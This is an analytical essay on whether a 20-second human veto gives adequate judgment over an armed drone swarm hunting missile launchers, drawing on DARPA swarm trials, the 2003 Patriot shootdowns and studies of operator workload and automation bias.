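A longer window gives the target more time to move. A launcher driving at 40 km per hour covers about 570 meters in 51 seconds, so the drone would have to keep following it and sending fresh pictures. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated swarm of drones and ground robots, where each report of a threat expires after a set time. A long lifetime gives a person more time to decide but increases the risk of acting on old information. The paper recommends basing the lifetime on how long people are likely to need as well as how often the sensors report. In that simulation someone has to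 authorize the mission, so a slow decision presumably delays it, whereas under a veto rule the attack goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

The Army could also keep the 20-second window and use three operators, who could check two targets each. Or the drones could start their countdowns eight seconds apart, which would delay the last attack by 40 seconds.

The last moment at which a veto works may come before or after the countdown ends. If the drone dives for several seconds after the countdown and a veto can still stop it, the operator has more time than the screen shows. If it starts its dive during the countdown and needs height to pull out, she has less. Testers would have to measure in flight how late a veto still works.

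One button could let the operator stop all six attacks without examining six pictures, and on a literal reading of the definition, it would probably make the swarm supervised. It could work well if the Army trained her to stop every attack she couldn't check. But she would then cancel four of every six attacks, most of them probably against real launchers, and the swarm would behave almost as if it needed her consent to attack.

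If the Army trained the operator to save the veto button for emergencies, she would rarely use it to stop an attack on a truck she hadn't looked at, because she would have no information showing that the truck was the wrong target.

Software could help by showing her the least certain targets first. That would catch a crane truck that barely reached the passing score, but not one the software labeled a launcher with high confidence.

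### When the radio link fails

If jamming blocks an operator's veto, the drone receives nothing, just as it would if she had chosen not to veto. Her console therefore has to send the drone a regular signal showing that a veto could get through. Receiving pictures from the drone doesn't show this, because they may still reach her after her own messages have stopped getting to the drone.

Designers then have to decide what a drone does when that signal stops. Suppose that over many missions the drones announce 200 targets, of which 190 are launchers and 10 are civilian trucks. When the link works, the operator stops eight out of ten attacks on civilian trucks and never vetoes an attack on a launcher. The table compares a link that always works with one that fails for half the targets of each kind.

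| | Launchers attacked | Civilian trucks attacked |
|---|---|---|
| The link always works | 190 | 2 |
| The link fails half the time, and the drones abort | 95 | 1 |
| The link fails half the time, and the drones continue | 190 | 6 |

If the drones continue instead of aborting, they attack twice as many launchers but six times as many civilian trucks. A commander who is losing aircraft might think the extra launchers justify the additional attacks on trucks, but the truck drivers' families would not.

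A swarm that continues its attack if its link is jammed probably isn't supervised, but the general standard doesn't automatically rule it out. The officials could decide that the commander exercised enough judgment when he planned the mission. In that case, they should assess the swarm as though it had no veto, because an enemy with a jammer in range can remove the veto.

A drone must stop or get new input when it can't keep within intended limits. This rule could settle the matter because those limits include "operational constraints" as well as time and area. If the commander planned the mission assuming that an operator could veto each attack, losing the link arguably takes the attack outside the commander's intentions, so the drones must stop. That argument fails if the commander ordered them to continue without contact.

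There are options between aborting and continuing. A drone could circle until contact returned, or fly back to the last place where the link worked, as long as its battery lasted. The commander could also choose the rule for each mission, letting the drones continue over an empty desert but not near a town.

Technology doesn't force either choice on the designers. *GURU* (2026) describes a program by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised several cooperating aircraft. In some trials, the aircraft operated without communications or GPS. Rescue services face a milder version of the same choice. One question in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines swarms for civilian emergencies, is what a swarm keeps doing when it loses its operator.

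### One person and 100 robots

The most relevant field trials come from OFFSET, a DARPA program that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

The study took place during the program's last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person at a time directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. On the study's main days, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real robots and at least 30 simulated ones. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate the person's workload every five seconds.

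Over 12 shifts, the algorithm put the person above the threshold for overload in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%. The overload came in clusters, reaching 16% of estimates during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors. The longest unbroken overload came soon afterward, while the person was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. It lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, long enough for ten 20-second veto windows to open and close one after another.

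The trials are good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that one person can check its targets, because nobody in them had to. The operator mostly assigned tasks to groups of robots, such as searching a building. The robots recognized enemies, civilians and bombs by reading printed square codes and looking them up in a table, so the trials did not test whether a crane truck might be mistaken for a launcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of the same exercise, asked whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles "in tactical maneuvers", which is also a question about directing them.

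The workload figures don't include measured visual workload, because the eye tracker didn't fit under the headset. Adams and colleagues used an average from an existing model instead. This gap matters for a veto scheme because an operator who has to study six pictures in 20 seconds would work mainly with her eyes.

Only two people took part, and both had helped develop the system since 2017, so an ordinary soldier might find the work harder. The two also had help from other team members, who watched for safety problems, changed batteries and looked after the equipment that relayed commands. But they worked long days in a cold building with experimental equipment, and a finished system might be easier to use.

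The trials also show that links fail without enemy interference. The robots needed a clear line of sight to a base station and lost contact from time to time. On a windy day, the team had to restart its radio network repeatedly during the first 90 minutes of a two-hour shift. If a swarm continued after losing contact, its operator could therefore lose the veto even in ordinary conditions. If it aborted instead, it might achieve very little.

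### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. These cases are only partly comparable to an offensive swarm, because the crews were defending themselves and others.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. A Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol indicating that a missile was heading straight at them. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because of a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

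The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide about this single track. At the eight seconds per target used in the timing calculation, an operator could examine seven targets in that time. The crew had plenty of time by that measure, but more time wouldn't necessarily have helped unless they had learned something new.

Several things kept them from learning it. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The computer's criteria for identifying radar-hunting missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with too little attention to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

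US Central Command's investigation found no negligence. The crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is worrying for a veto scheme because it means trained people can follow the rules, have a minute to think, and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

A second Patriot unit killed a US Navy pilot that April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Adding people, like the three operators who could each check two launchers, may not help if whatever misleads the first person also misleads the others.

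The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the war. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board considered the missile defense a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries and so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board said that "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq didn't launch, and it called for more operator oversight and control.

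An earlier Army Research Laboratory team had also recommended more effective operator control, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The team's other main recommendation was to re-examine how much expertise a crew needs. The problem persisted twenty years later. In December 2024, an American warship mistook an American fighter for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

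The operator of the launcher swarm would have some advantages over a Patriot crew. She would see a camera picture instead of a symbol, and she wouldn't believe a missile was about to hit her. If unsure, she could let the truck go. But she would have a third as much time to decide, possibly six targets at once, and a label from software that she had usually found to be right. In a busy area, the drones, like the Patriot batteries, would see far more harmless objects than enemy ones.

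### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people supervise an armed swarm. The closest studies each cover part of the operator's job.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to report its color. Their accuracy barely changed when the swarm grew or shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, but it fell when the swarm grew by eight and improved when it shrank by eight.

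This suggests that a sudden burst of announcements might be harder to handle than a steady flow. The evidence is weak, because the viewers were members of the public recruited online, and noticing a missing dot is much simpler than telling a launcher from a crane truck. Hunt and colleagues also point out that machines can do most of the monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

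**Identifying a target in a few seconds.** In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 West Point cadets to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets had seven or ten seconds and could use the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

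One encouraging result was that cadets changed their answers less often than people of similar age and education had in an earlier survey of the public. They paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested extensively than to whether it was a machine. Training may therefore help operators trust software about as much as they should.

But in the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, the cadets identified only 77% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would get half right. Real operators would practice much longer, so the figure doesn't predict their accuracy, but it shows that eight seconds and a picture don't guarantee a correct decision.

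The cadets also probably did better than they would have under a veto scheme, because they gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas the swarm's operator would see the label "launcher" along with the picture. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people make more errors of this kind when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better recognition software could therefore make the operator worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

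### Judgment at launch, with the veto as an extra

A supporter of the launcher swarm could accept all of this evidence and still argue that the scheme meets the standard. He would follow the official reading, under which the commander exercises the necessary judgment through choices made before launch. Any remaining mistakes the operator stops would then be a bonus. Even if she can examine only two targets out of six, that is two more than in a swarm with no veto, which the officials could also approve.

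In the first senior review, officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Planning takes place before launch, so they can count the commander's decisions at that stage as part of that judgment.

An article in Just Security supports this view, describing human control as a series of judgments made over a weapon's whole life rather than one act by one person, such as pulling a trigger. Engineers, testers, the commander and the operator would each contribute some of the judgment, so it would be a mistake to look for all of it in a 20-second window.

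The veto can also help in ways that the number of targets examined doesn't measure. If the first two pictures both show crane trucks, the operator can stop the whole swarm and tell the commander that the software is failing. She can only prevent attacks, so she can't order one on a target the software has rejected. Kahn and colleagues describe how the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. A swarm that fires only at targets its software has accepted, subject to a human veto, couldn't make that particular mistake.

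### The veto in place of judgment

A critic would reply that the commander may judge less carefully because he knows the operator has a veto. He might search a larger area or lower the software's passing score, expecting her to catch mistakes. The operator might let a doubtful target through because he approved the mission. If a drone then destroys a crane truck, each of them can blame the other's decision, although neither decided that this truck was a launcher.

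The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, an article about drone swarms in Ukraine, explains why nobody can repair this afterward. Designers determine where the human decision comes when they design the swarm, and a commander can't later find a decision that the design never required. The article supports keeping complete, tamper-proof records but considers them insufficient. In a veto scheme, a record of the operator's commands would look the same for a target she studied and accepted as for one she never saw, because she vetoed neither.

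A veto also makes it easier for the operator to let a bad attack proceed than to stop it. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An operator who lets a bad attack proceed has only failed to act, but if she vetoes an attack on a real launcher and the launcher shoots down an aircraft the next day, people may blame her for the veto.

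A person can have a choice and still be unable to prevent harm. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in drone oversight, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The researchers rigged the final trial so that every action led to a crash, even though some looked sensible, and then asked participants about moral responsibility. The swarm's operator could at least stop every attack. But if she were ordered to veto only clear mistakes, she would have no real choice about the four pictures she never reached.

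Speed is also a questionable reason for using a veto. A swarm with a veto window is faster than one that needs consent only when it attacks targets the operator hasn't finished examining, or when her messages can't get through. If she studies a picture for eight seconds and approves the attack, a drone that needs her consent can attack immediately, while a drone under the veto rule waits out the rest of the countdown.

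The supporter can accept this and say that the commander already authorized these attacks. The disagreement is then about whether the officials would approve the same mission without a veto, which they could answer. If they would, the veto is an extra safeguard, and it does little harm if it sometimes fails. If they would approve it only because an operator is watching, the veto has to work when six targets appear together and the enemy is jamming, and under the 20-second scheme it does not.

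### Open desert and a town

Suppose the software mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a launcher, and the swarm hunts six launchers in an open desert that ten civilian trucks cross during the mission. The swarm will announce a civilian truck as a target about once in ten missions. If the announcements come in a burst of about six and the operator examines two, the drones will attack a civilian truck about once in 15 missions.

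The same swarm then hunts six launchers around a town with 600 civilian trucks. It also announces about six of the trucks as targets, so half of its announcements are wrong. If the announcements arrive in two bursts of six, the operator examines four pictures and leaves eight unexamined. On average, four of those eight show civilian trucks, and the drones attack all four, even if she makes no mistakes on the pictures she examines.

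Spacing out the countdowns would let her examine all 12 pictures. If she still missed one mistake in five, the drones would attack about one civilian truck per mission. That is a large improvement, but hunting in the town with a good veto would still be far more dangerous than hunting in the desert with a poor one, so the commander's choice of where to hunt affects the result more than the veto does.

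In the desert, the supporter therefore has the better argument. If the commander has checked the area recently, keeps the mission short and has good evidence about the software, he has made most of the decisions that matter. The swarm could meet the general standard even if the operator sometimes couldn't keep up and the officials refused to call it supervised. The officials would still have to decide whether one civilian truck in 15 missions was acceptable.

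The critic is right that in the town, somebody has to judge each target when a drone finds it, as with the launcher that ended up beside a clinic. The operator has to see what is around the launcher, so a close-up picture wouldn't be enough. She might recognize the vehicle in eight seconds but need much longer to notice a bus stop behind it and decide whether to accept the risk.

A veto window over an offensive swarm could conceivably meet the standard if the drones attacked one at a time, showed the operator each target's surroundings, and aborted whenever the link failed. But an operator with time to veto each attack would also have time to approve it, so the officials should ask why the team chose a veto instead of requiring approval.

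### Equipment and people

A launcher remains a military target when its crew parks, drives away or turns off the radar. A commander can therefore sensibly decide before launching the drones that they may attack it, depending on the danger to nearby civilians.

A commander who sends a swarm to hunt enemy soldiers can't know in advance which of them will be surrendering or too badly wounded to fight when the drones find them. The law of war forbids attacking soldiers in either condition. The drones may also meet armed men who aren't soldiers, such as police officers or farmers guarding their sheep. Limits on time and area can reduce the number of people the drones encounter, but they don't determine which of them the drones may lawfully attack.

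The operator would therefore have to supply most of the judgment during the veto window. She might need longer than eight seconds to see what a person was doing, and she would have to keep watching in case he put down his weapon. With six people on her screen, she could miss one raising his hands while she watched another closely.

Even with one target and a perfect link, the operator's last chance to stop the attack would come three seconds before the point of no return. A soldier who surrendered after that would die unless the drone could recognize the surrender and turn away. The same delay exists under a consent rule, but in that case somebody has at least looked at the soldier and decided to attack him. If the Pentagon wanted a swarm to target people, a 20-second veto over several attacks at once would be very hard to reconcile with appropriate human judgment.
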